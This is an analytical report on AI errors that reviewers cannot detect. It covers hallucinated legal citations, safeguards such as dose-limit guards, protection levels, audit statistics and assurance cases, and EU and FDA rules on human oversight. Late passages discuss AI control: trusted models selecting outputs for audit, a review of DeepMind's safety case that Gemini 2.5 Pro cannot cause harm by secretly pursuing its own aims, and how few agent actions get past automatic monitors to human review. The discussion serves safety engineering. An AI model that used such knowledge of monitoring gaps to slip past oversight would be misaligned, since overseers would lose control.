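Measuring an error rate requires checking a known number of outputs. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Magesh and colleagues, which found that specialised legal research tools hallucinated at rates of 17 to 33 per cent. These rates aren't the share of court filings with errors, because lawyers correct some answers before filing and don't use others.

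The selection also makes AI errors look easier to detect than they are. In the formula, s may be fairly high for an invented ruling, but it is lower for a real ruling that doesn't support the argument, and close to zero for a failed drug forecast.

### Testing the verdict of "human error"

In the extradition case, the CPS accepted that AI had probably invented the rulings, but described the "operative cause" as human error because its lawyer had not verified them (Rowe, *CPS caught citing ‘non-existent’ cases after lawyer uses AI, judge says*). One way to test such a claim is to ask whether a competent person with the same information and time would have recognised the error.

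| Wrong output | Person at the end of the chain | Could that person have recognised it in time? | Who else could have acted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented rulings | Lawyer who filed them | Yes | Supervisors and colleagues |
| Invented football match | Police commander who wrote the report | Yes | The force's intelligence unit |
| Horizon shortfall | Sub-postmaster | No | The Post Office and Fujitsu |
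| Patriot's wrong label | Operator | Probably not | Designers of the displays and procedures |
| Reading from the 737 MAX's faulty sensor | Pilots | Probably not, though they could override MCAS | Boeing |

"Human error" is an accurate but incomplete explanation of what went wrong in the lawyers' cases. In *Ayinde*, the High Court decided not to begin contempt proceedings against the barrister, partly because the people who trained and supervised her might also have been at fault. The court also noted that the legal profession had already published plenty of guidance on AI, and concluded that guidance alone was not enough.

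The verdict is much weaker for the 737 MAX. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by the US National Transportation Safety Board of the two crashes and a third flight that narrowly avoided one. The three crews responded differently, and none responded as Boeing had assumed in its safety analysis, so the fault more likely lies in the assumption than in the crews. A safeguard that compared the sensors would not have depended on that assumption.

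Kahn and colleagues also quote David Zipper, a transport researcher, who objects to the common claim that human error alone causes 94 per cent of American car crashes. He argues that blaming road users implies that nobody else could have prevented the crashes.

Blame can also fall on the person whose name is on the last document. In *Ayinde*, a paralegal had sent the email about "cosmetic errors", and the first judge had no way of knowing that she had not written it. The client later allowed the court to see confidential correspondence, which showed that the barrister had drafted the email and the solicitor had approved it. The High Court found that the paralegal was not at fault in any way. In a Colorado case that Vaquill describes, a lawyer discovered the false citations before a hearing, did not tell the court and then falsely blamed an intern.

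Who an organisation blames for an error affects where it looks for others. After the extradition case, the CPS reviewed 78 other cases linked to the same lawyer, found no concerns and called the episode an isolated incident. A few months later, it had to admit that a prosecutor had cited another non-existent ruling in the High Court. UA.News' *CPS prosecutor cited a non-existent precedent in the High Court* reports that this one probably came from an AI-generated summary in an internet search. Reviewing one lawyer's cases could not show whether colleagues who researched the same way were making the same mistake.

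## Engineering analysis that limits the harm of undetected errors

Engineers who design aircraft, reactors and medical pumps have to plan for errors that nobody will find in time, whereas inquiries start from an error that someone has already found. For each wrong output, the engineers ask how much harm it could do if nobody caught it.

Suppose an AI system produces 10,000 outputs a year, of which 200 are wrong. Reviewers catch 40 per cent of the errors, and the other 120 cost £1,000 each, or £120,000 in total. Doubling the detection rate to 80 per cent would cut the loss to £40,000. Limiting the damage from each error to £100 would cut the loss to £12,000, even at the original detection rate. Limiting the damage does not require reviewers to get better at recognising errors, so it is especially useful when the errors are undetectable.

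### Which safeguards come first

Engineers generally prefer removing a danger to relying on someone to respond to it. *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics* (2026), on the Large Hadron Collider and its underground experiments, lists safeguards in order, from eliminating the hazard to emergency response.

The same sequence applies to an example from the University of York's Centre for Assuring Autonomy. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) discusses an AI system that recommends treatment for sepsis in intensive care. One danger is that it recommends a vasopressor, a drug that raises blood pressure, for a patient whose blood pressure is already high.

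| Safeguard | Example for the sepsis system |
|---|---|
| Remove the hazard | Don't let the AI recommend vasopressors |
| Make the design safer | Penalise the model in training for recommending them to patients with high blood pressure |
| Put a barrier in the way | Make the drug pump refuse doses above a limit |
| Protect automatically | Make the pump cut the dose if blood pressure rises too far |
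| Limit the damage | Keep treatment for high blood pressure at the bedside |
| Set procedures | Require a doctor to approve each recommendation |
| Respond to emergencies | Call the resuscitation team |

The order of the safeguards in the table matters because those at the top work even if nobody notices the error. Vasopressors work within minutes, so by the time the monitor shows that the dose was wrong, the patient has already received some of it. A slightly excessive dose may never be noticed, because sepsis itself makes blood pressure unstable and staff may blame the disease.

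The place of human monitoring is less clear. Habli and colleagues list human oversight as a possible control, along with redundancy, diversity and monitoring. They note that partly automated systems have usually relied heavily on human oversight, but give two reasons to doubt it: the AI may not show how it reached its answer, and staff may not feel safe disagreeing with the AI.

A fixed rank for human monitoring would also hide large differences in how much evidence people have independently of the AI. A nurse who takes the patient's blood pressure herself has such evidence, while a doctor who approves a recommendation after reading the same record as the AI may have none. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) treats oversight as one layer of a larger risk management system, because oversight cannot address every risk and human intervention brings its own risks.

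### Guards and dose limits

Automatic barriers are easiest to build when safety depends on a few things that a machine can measure. In *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) use the term "viability domain" for the region of operation in which a system remains safe. A nuclear plant's protection system, for example, can keep the reactor within this region by monitoring a few pressures, temperatures and flows, without a detailed picture of the core.

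A guard can enforce such limits without information about how the AI reached its answer. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend a guard when an answer is difficult to produce but simpler to check. Because the guard is simpler than the AI, engineers can test it much more thoroughly.

Medical infusion pumps already limit the harm an undetected error can do. *Limits of Safe AI Deployment* (Manheim and Homewood, 2025) notes that these pumps have set dose ranges and flow rates, although staff still have to monitor them. If a patient needs 4 milligrams of a drug per hour and the pump refuses anything above 10, an unnoticed error can't raise the dose above that limit.

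| What the AI recommends | What the pump does |
|---|---|
| 40 mg per hour, ten times too much | Refuses |
| 8 mg per hour, twice too much | Delivers it |
| No drug at all | Delivers nothing |
| 4 mg per hour of the wrong drug | Delivers it, if that drug's limit allows |

A limit of 6 milligrams would stop the double dose, but it would also block treatment for a patient who needs 9. The limit should therefore allow doses that most patients can tolerate, even if some of those doses are wrong, and block doses that could kill them.

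The designer also has to decide what the pump does after it refuses a dose. Stopping a vasopressor suddenly can make blood pressure collapse, so it may be safer to continue the last approved dose and call a doctor. Limits on single actions may not be enough. An AI agent that can't make a payment above £1,000 could still make 100 payments of £900, so the total needs a limit too.

*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) describes how faulty code at Knight Capital, an American trading firm, sent more than four million orders to the market within 45 minutes in 2012 and cost the firm more than $460 million. A cap on orders per minute could have stopped most of those orders, even if nobody knew what was wrong with the code.

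A limit is much harder to set when the output is a statement. If a program reports that a scan shows no tumour, the report contains no number to cap. A hospital could still require a second reading for every high-risk patient, whatever the program reports. For the drug forecast, a guard could block drugs that are dangerous in combination with the patient's other medicines, but it couldn't identify which of the remaining drugs will work.

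### Safeguards that fail without anyone noticing

A guard can also break. If the pump's dose limit stops working, nobody may notice until the pump delivers a dose the limit should have blocked. Engineers in functional safety, the branch of engineering that covers protective devices, call this a dangerous undetected failure.

Many devices test themselves continuously. Diagnostic coverage is the share of dangerous failures that these tests find. If a device has 0.04 dangerous failures a month on average and its diagnostic coverage is 75 per cent, the rate of undetected dangerous failures, λ, is 0.01 a month. Undetected failures remain until someone tests the device by hand.

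If someone does this every T months, the average probability that the device is not working when it is needed is approximately

λ × T / 2

If a guard fails at a rate λ and is tested at intervals of T, the chance that it fails between two tests is about λ × T. The failure is equally likely to occur at any time in the interval, so on average it goes undetected for half the interval. The chance that the guard is not working at a random moment is therefore about λ × T / 2. With λ = 0.01 a month, this is 0.01 × 12 / 2 = 0.06, or 6 per cent, for yearly tests and 0.5 per cent for monthly tests.

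The formula assumes that the manual test finds every remaining failure and that repairs are quick. Suppose the monthly test finds only 90 per cent of failures, and the rest last until an overhaul every five years. The undetected failures contribute 0.1 × 0.01 × 60 / 2 = 0.03, while those the test can find contribute only 0.0045. The tenth of failures that the test misses causes most of the risk, so testing every week would hardly help.

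This calculation suits lasting faults in AI systems, such as a broken data feed or the faulty queries behind Allegheny County's child-welfare scores. If the county had regularly run families with known histories through the system, it could have found the missing data much sooner.

The formula doesn't describe one-off wrong answers. If a language model invents a ruling on Tuesday, the test it passed on Monday didn't prevent the error, and a test on Wednesday won't correct it. The formula also doesn't describe a blind spot that the model has had from the start, which more frequent tests can reveal only if they include the kind of case the model gets wrong.

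### A limit on an error the pilot cannot see

A pilot who uses satellite navigation can't see how far the displayed position is from the true one, so aviation engineers calculate how large the error could be. Navipedia's *Integrity* (2011), an encyclopaedia entry, defines integrity as the trust users can place in the information, including the system's ability to warn them in time when they shouldn't use it.

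- The alert limit is the largest position error that is acceptable for a particular use, such as landing.
- The protection level is a calculated bound on the position error. The true error may exceed it only with a very small probability, which engineers choose in advance.
- The time to alert is the longest acceptable delay between the error becoming too large and the warning. For systems that use ground stations to monitor the satellites, it can be six seconds.

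ESA's *Aircraft integrity* (2020) shows the protection level as a circle around the aircraft, inside a wider circle for the alert limit. If the alert limit is 40 metres, for example, the system warns the pilot when the protection level grows to 40 metres.

| True error, which the pilot can't see | Protection level | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 5 m | 25 m | The pilot uses the position safely |
| 5 m | 50 m | The system warns the pilot, although the position is good |
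| 30 m | 25 m | The protection level is too low, but the error is still acceptable |
| 45 m | 25 m | The pilot relies on a dangerously wrong position |

Engineers call the case in the last row hazardously misleading information, and it is an undetectable error in this report's sense. Integrity requirements make it extremely rare. According to Navipedia, accuracy in aviation is typically stated as a limit that 95 per cent of errors stay below, while integrity requirements cover 99.999 to 99.9999999 per cent of errors.

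Several research groups have tried to calculate protection levels for machine learning. *Protection Levels for Vision-Based Pose Estimation* (Beyer Bruvik, Valentin and colleagues, 2026) does so for a camera-based landing aid. A neural network marks known points in the image, such as the four corners of the runway, and software uses them to calculate the aircraft's position and orientation.

Four corners give eight coordinates, and the software calculates six unknowns from them. The two extra coordinates let it check for mistakes. If the network misplaces one corner, the four points may not fit any possible view of the runway, and the software can reject them. But if the network shifts all four corners to exactly where they would appear from another aircraft position, they fit perfectly and the calculated position is wrong.

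If any combination of mistakes is possible, the error has no upper limit and the protection level is infinite. Engineers get a finite value by listing the conditions they consider possible, including the absence of any fault, and giving each a probability. The protection level is the smallest distance ℓ for which

Σ P(condition) × P(error exceeds ℓ and the check finds nothing, given that condition) ≤ I − U

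I is the total risk the engineers accept, and U is the part they set aside for rare combinations of faults that the system doesn't check. The protection level is therefore only as reliable as the list and the probabilities. *Integrity and Credibility in Navigation* (2026) makes the same point about navigation in general, and adds that an ordinary uncertainty interval isn't automatically a protection level, even when its coverage is right. A conformal set that contains the right answer 95 per cent of the time would fall far short of aviation's requirements.

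The network's uncertainty estimates also have to be accurate. *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System* (2025) explains that an overconfident network causes the check to raise too many alarms, while an underconfident one makes the check less sensitive to faults.

An earlier attempt at learned estimates fell far short of aviation standards. *Data-Driven Protection Levels for Camera and 3D Map-based Safe Urban Localization* (2021) used a neural network to estimate protection levels in city streets. When the true error was allowed to exceed the protection level 1 per cent of the time, the method met that limit, but with many false alarms. At lower limits, either the failure rate exceeded the limit or the protection levels became much looser. The least strict integrity requirement in Navipedia's range is 1,000 times stricter than 1 per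 cent.

*Beyond Dead Reckoning* (2026) proposes a way to locate vehicles in road tunnels. It rightly calls its own bound only a candidate until tests show how often the bound holds, how often the system wrongly reports that it is safe, and how quickly it raises an alert.

The method would be difficult to apply to a language model's diagnosis. A position can be wrong by 5 metres or 50, but there is no comparable scale for mistaking lung cancer for pneumonia. Asking the model again doesn't give an independent measurement, because repeated answers can all be wrong in the same way, like the four shifted corners. The method is more promising for drug doses, since a doctor could say how large an error a patient can tolerate.

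### How much an audit can show

An organisation can also audit a random sample of past outputs. If a share p of all outputs are wrong, the chance that n randomly chosen outputs contain no errors is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5 per cent when p is about 3/n. If an audit of n outputs finds no errors, the organisation can therefore be 95 per cent confident that the error rate is at most about 3/n, or 1 per cent for 300 outputs.

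This assumes that the auditor recognises every error. If she recognises only a share s of them, the limit becomes

3 / (n × s)

If an auditor catches half of the errors, a clean audit of 300 outputs shows only that the error rate is below 2 per cent. If she catches a tenth, it shows only that the rate is below 10 per cent. If she can't recognise the errors at all, as when she reviews drug forecasts before anyone knows the outcomes, a clean audit sets no limit on the error rate.

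An organisation can estimate s by planting errors, but the result depends on which errors it plants. Suppose an auditor of legal briefs catches every invented ruling but never notices when a real ruling fails to support the argument. If the planted errors are split equally between the two kinds, the estimate of s will be 0.5. If nine tenths of the errors that actually occur are misused rulings, the true value is 0.1, and the limit for 300 briefs rises from 2 to 10 per cent.

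The auditor's skill can also change. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026) discusses methods in which a trusted AI model chooses which of a more capable model's outputs people should audit. These methods usually assume that an audit always reveals an attack. If auditors lose skill, the methods become less safe even with the same trusted model and audit budget. For example, if s falls from 0.8 to 0.4, the limit from 300 clean audits rises from 1.25 to 2.5 per cent, with no change in the audit report.

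Audits can't establish the very low failure rates that some systems need. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of a critical system that must fail less than once in a billion hours. Showing this by observation alone would take about three billion hours without a failure, or more than 340,000 years. They argue that such systems need different methods of development and justification, because trying harder with everyday methods is not enough.

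### Decisions that someone can reverse

An error does less harm if someone can undo the decision. Manheim and Homewood give the example of banks, which sometimes discover a fraud in time to reverse the payment.

The time available to correct an error matters as much as the detection rate. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) proposes measuring how long AI developers take to deal with a harmful action by one of their AI agents, from the action to the automatic flag, from the flag to a person's review, and from the review to the remedy. Suppose the flag takes one minute, the review another three hours, and the remedy 20 minutes more. If payments become final after an hour, the company will be too late to reverse any wrong payment, even if it detects all of them.

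*From Governance Norms to Enforceable Controls* (2026) notes that stopping an AI agent before it acts is often safer, because some harm can't be reversed. For instance, a bank could hold large payments for a day. But a delay helps only if new evidence, such as a complaint from the account holder, might arrive during it.

A patient's progress gives doctors new evidence about whether the drug forecast was right. Suppose the forecast wrongly predicts a response in 30 patients, and doctors replace the drug if a review shows it isn't working. If the first review is after 12 weeks, these patients spend a total of 360 weeks on a drug that doesn't help them. A review after six weeks halves that. A review after one week would be too early, because antidepressants often take several weeks to work and doctors would stop some that would have helped.

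A wrong forecast that a drug will fail is harder to correct, because the patient takes something else and nothing prompts the doctor to reconsider the first drug. A clinic could add a reminder to reconsider it if the alternative hasn't worked, which would help even though nobody knows the forecast was wrong.

Organisations can limit the damage from a faulty update by releasing updates in stages. In July 2024, an update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. *Lessons from External Review* cites this as a case of one accepted change causing severe harm under ordinary oversight. If the company had sent the update to 1 per cent of those computers first, about 85,000 would have crashed, and the company could have stopped the release before it reached the rest.

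Releasing an update to a few sites first works for crashes because users notice them immediately. But if an update makes a scan-reading program miss more tumours, the hospital may see nothing unusual for months. Suppose the update raises the error rate from 1 to 2 per cent, and an auditor who catches half of the errors checks 300 outputs. She will find three errors on average, compared with 1.5 for the old version, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The hospital would need a larger sample or a longer trial before releasing the update everywhere.

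It also helps to decide in advance what would stop the release. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) recommends tying the decision to withdraw a system to specific failure thresholds. Otherwise, managers who have already paid for the update may explain away the first bad results.

### Safeguards that fail together

Common-mode failure affects guards as well as human reviewers. Suppose an AI system gives a dangerous dose in 1 per cent of cases, and a guard, tested separately, lets through 1 per cent of dangerous doses. If the failures were independent, a dangerous dose would reach one patient in 10,000.

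Now suppose that a tenth of the AI's dangerous doses have a cause that also disables the guard. These doses alone reach one patient in 1,000. The other nine tenths add fewer than one in 10,000, so the total is about 11 times the first estimate. Catching all of those other doses would barely reduce the total, so the designers have to find the shared cause.

In this example, the cause might be the patient's weight. If a nurse enters a child's weight as 44 kilograms when it is 44 pounds, or about 20 kilograms, the AI recommends more than twice the right dose. A guard that calculates its limit from the same wrong weight allows the overdose, and a doctor who checks the calculation may too. A scale connected directly to the pump would remove the dependence on the entered weight, and so would a maximum dose based on the child's age, as long as the age is right.

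In a common alternative, a second system developed independently does the same job and engineers compare the results. Bloomfield and Rushby have little doubt that this increases reliability overall, but it is very difficult to measure by how much, or to show that it helps in a particular case. Someone who wants to claim a large benefit should therefore test both systems on the same difficult cases.

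### The human reviewer in an assurance case

Engineers combine all this evidence in an assurance case. The British nuclear industry adopted safety cases in 1965, after the 1957 Windscale reactor fire. Habli and colleagues quote a British defence standard that describes a safety case as an argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a specific use in a specific environment.

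A persuasive safety case is easy to write for a system that isn't safe. Habli and colleagues acknowledge that safety cases can turn into paperwork, as an inquiry found after a British Nimrod aircraft was lost over Afghanistan in 2006. They also acknowledge that there is little robust evidence that safety cases improve safety. Bloomfield and Rushby consider complacency and confirmation bias the main dangers. They recommend recording specific doubts, called defeaters, and requiring developers either to answer each one or to accept it openly as a remaining risk.

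An assurance case should treat human review like any other component. If a doctor approves every output, the case should give her error detection rate, how it was measured, and the conditions under which it holds.

Suppose a hospital wants to show that no more than one output in 1,000 is an error that its reviewers miss. If the AI is wrong at most 2 per cent of the time, the reviewers must catch at least 95 per cent of its errors, because 0.02 × 0.05 = 0.001. By the rule for audits, they would have to catch about 60 planted errors in a row to show this with 95 per cent confidence. If they missed 3 of the 60, their true miss rate could plausibly be as high as 14 per cent, and nearly 3 outputs in 1,000 might be undetected errors.

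| Claim | Evidence | Doubt that the hospital must answer |
|---|---|---|
| The AI is wrong at most 2% of the time | A random audit, adjusted for errors the auditors miss | Are new patients like those in the audit? |
| Reviewers catch at least 95% of its errors | Planted errors in ordinary work | Are real errors harder to recognise? |
| Reviewers have enough time | Records of review times and queues | What happens on a busy night? |
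| Reviewers keep their skill | Regular tests without the AI | Do new staff ever learn to work without it? |

For undetectable errors, the detection rate in the second row is zero, so the safety case should not rely on reviewers to catch them. The hospital then has to show that the AI makes such errors in fewer than one case in 1,000, or that other safeguards limit the harm.

*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper on AI-written software, proposes similar indicators. It also suggests comparing how often a reviewer overrides the AI with how often the AI is wrong. If the AI makes errors and the reviewer never overrides it, the organisation can't count her as a safeguard, even if accepting all the AI's output is her best policy.

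Published safety cases don't always measure undetected errors. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) describes a system in which an AI and a person evaluate bids for contracts. Their inconsistency rate was 2.8 per cent, below the limit of 5 per cent with 95 per cent confidence, and the paper concludes that the organisation can safely adopt the system. But this rate doesn't include errors they share, such as when both overrate the same weak bid.

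An outside review can expose such gaps. In *Lessons from External Review*, six people spent about four person-months examining Google DeepMind's argument that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by secretly pursuing its own aims. The argument relied partly on the claim that people under ordinary oversight can't cause severe harm. The reviewers rejected that claim because of cases such as CrowdStrike and Knight Capital. They also thought the argument gave too little detail about which oversight would apply to the model, though they praised it as unusually explicit. They worked mainly from published documents, so DeepMind may have had evidence they didn't see.

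Measuring the reviewers alone isn't enough if they see very few of the outputs. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* estimates that less than 0.01 per cent of AI agents' activity reaches dedicated human safety review. Whether a flaw is caught therefore depends mostly on the automatic monitors that filter what people see. The paper recommends planting flaws and measuring how many get past both the monitors and the people, including flaws that reviewers never saw.

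The case also needs updating. *An Updatable Process to Assess Human Interaction with Artificial Intelligence* (Post, Woods and IJtsma, 2025) argues that some of a designer's assumptions about how people will use a system will prove wrong in operation, so someone has to keep checking them. Many projects don't study the users' work closely enough to make good assumptions in the first place. *Assurance of AI and autonomous technology in complex environments* (Preston, Sujan and Habli, 2025) reviewed 22 projects from York's own research programme and found that only one, on AI for ambulance services, had used a method for understanding the wider work system.

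### What the law requires of human review

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems, including many used in medicine, policing and public services, so that people can oversee them effectively once the rules for these systems apply. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people overseeing a system must be able to understand its abilities and limits, watch for malfunctions, interpret its outputs correctly and remain aware of automation bias. They must also be able to disregard or reverse an output and to stop the system.

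A hospital could do all of this for the drug forecast. Its doctors could learn how often the model is wrong, notice when its data feed breaks, and refuse to follow its forecasts, but they still couldn't tell when a particular forecast was wrong. Article 14 sets no minimum detection rate, so a hospital could probably comply if the law requires only oversight of the system as a whole. If effective oversight means catching individual errors before they cause harm, no hospital could comply for this kind of forecast.

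Manheim and Homewood criticise the Act for relying on oversight without evidence that it works or a clear definition of what it requires. They argue that a developer or organisation using AI should have to show that its oversight is sufficient for the risks, and that having a person involved doesn't show this. An assurance case with a measured detection rate would be one way to show it.

For some systems that identify people from a distance, such as by their faces, Article 14 also requires two competent people to verify a match separately before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions. This should catch some mistakes, but if the camera image is blurred and the suspect looks very much like the real offender, both people may make the same mistake as the software.

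The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) doesn't regulate software that supports clinical decisions as a medical device if the software meets four conditions. One is that health professionals can independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that they don't have to rely primarily on the software. The exemption excludes programs that analyse medical images, such as the one that reads chest scans.

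The FDA explains these conditions in its nonbinding guidance on clinical decision support software, revised in January 2026. The guidance recommends telling users in plain language what data the software uses, how it reaches its recommendations and how well it has performed in tests. Software for urgent decisions generally doesn't meet the condition that users can review the basis for its advice, because they may not have time.

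This approach helps with undetectable errors because the FDA can require the developer to provide evidence that the software is safe and effective if users can't review the basis for its advice. The doctor is then no longer the only check. But as with explanations, a doctor could review the whole basis for the drug forecast and still not know whether the forecast is right. The software could therefore meet the condition that users can review the basis for its advice and still make undetectable errors, although it might fail one of the other conditions.
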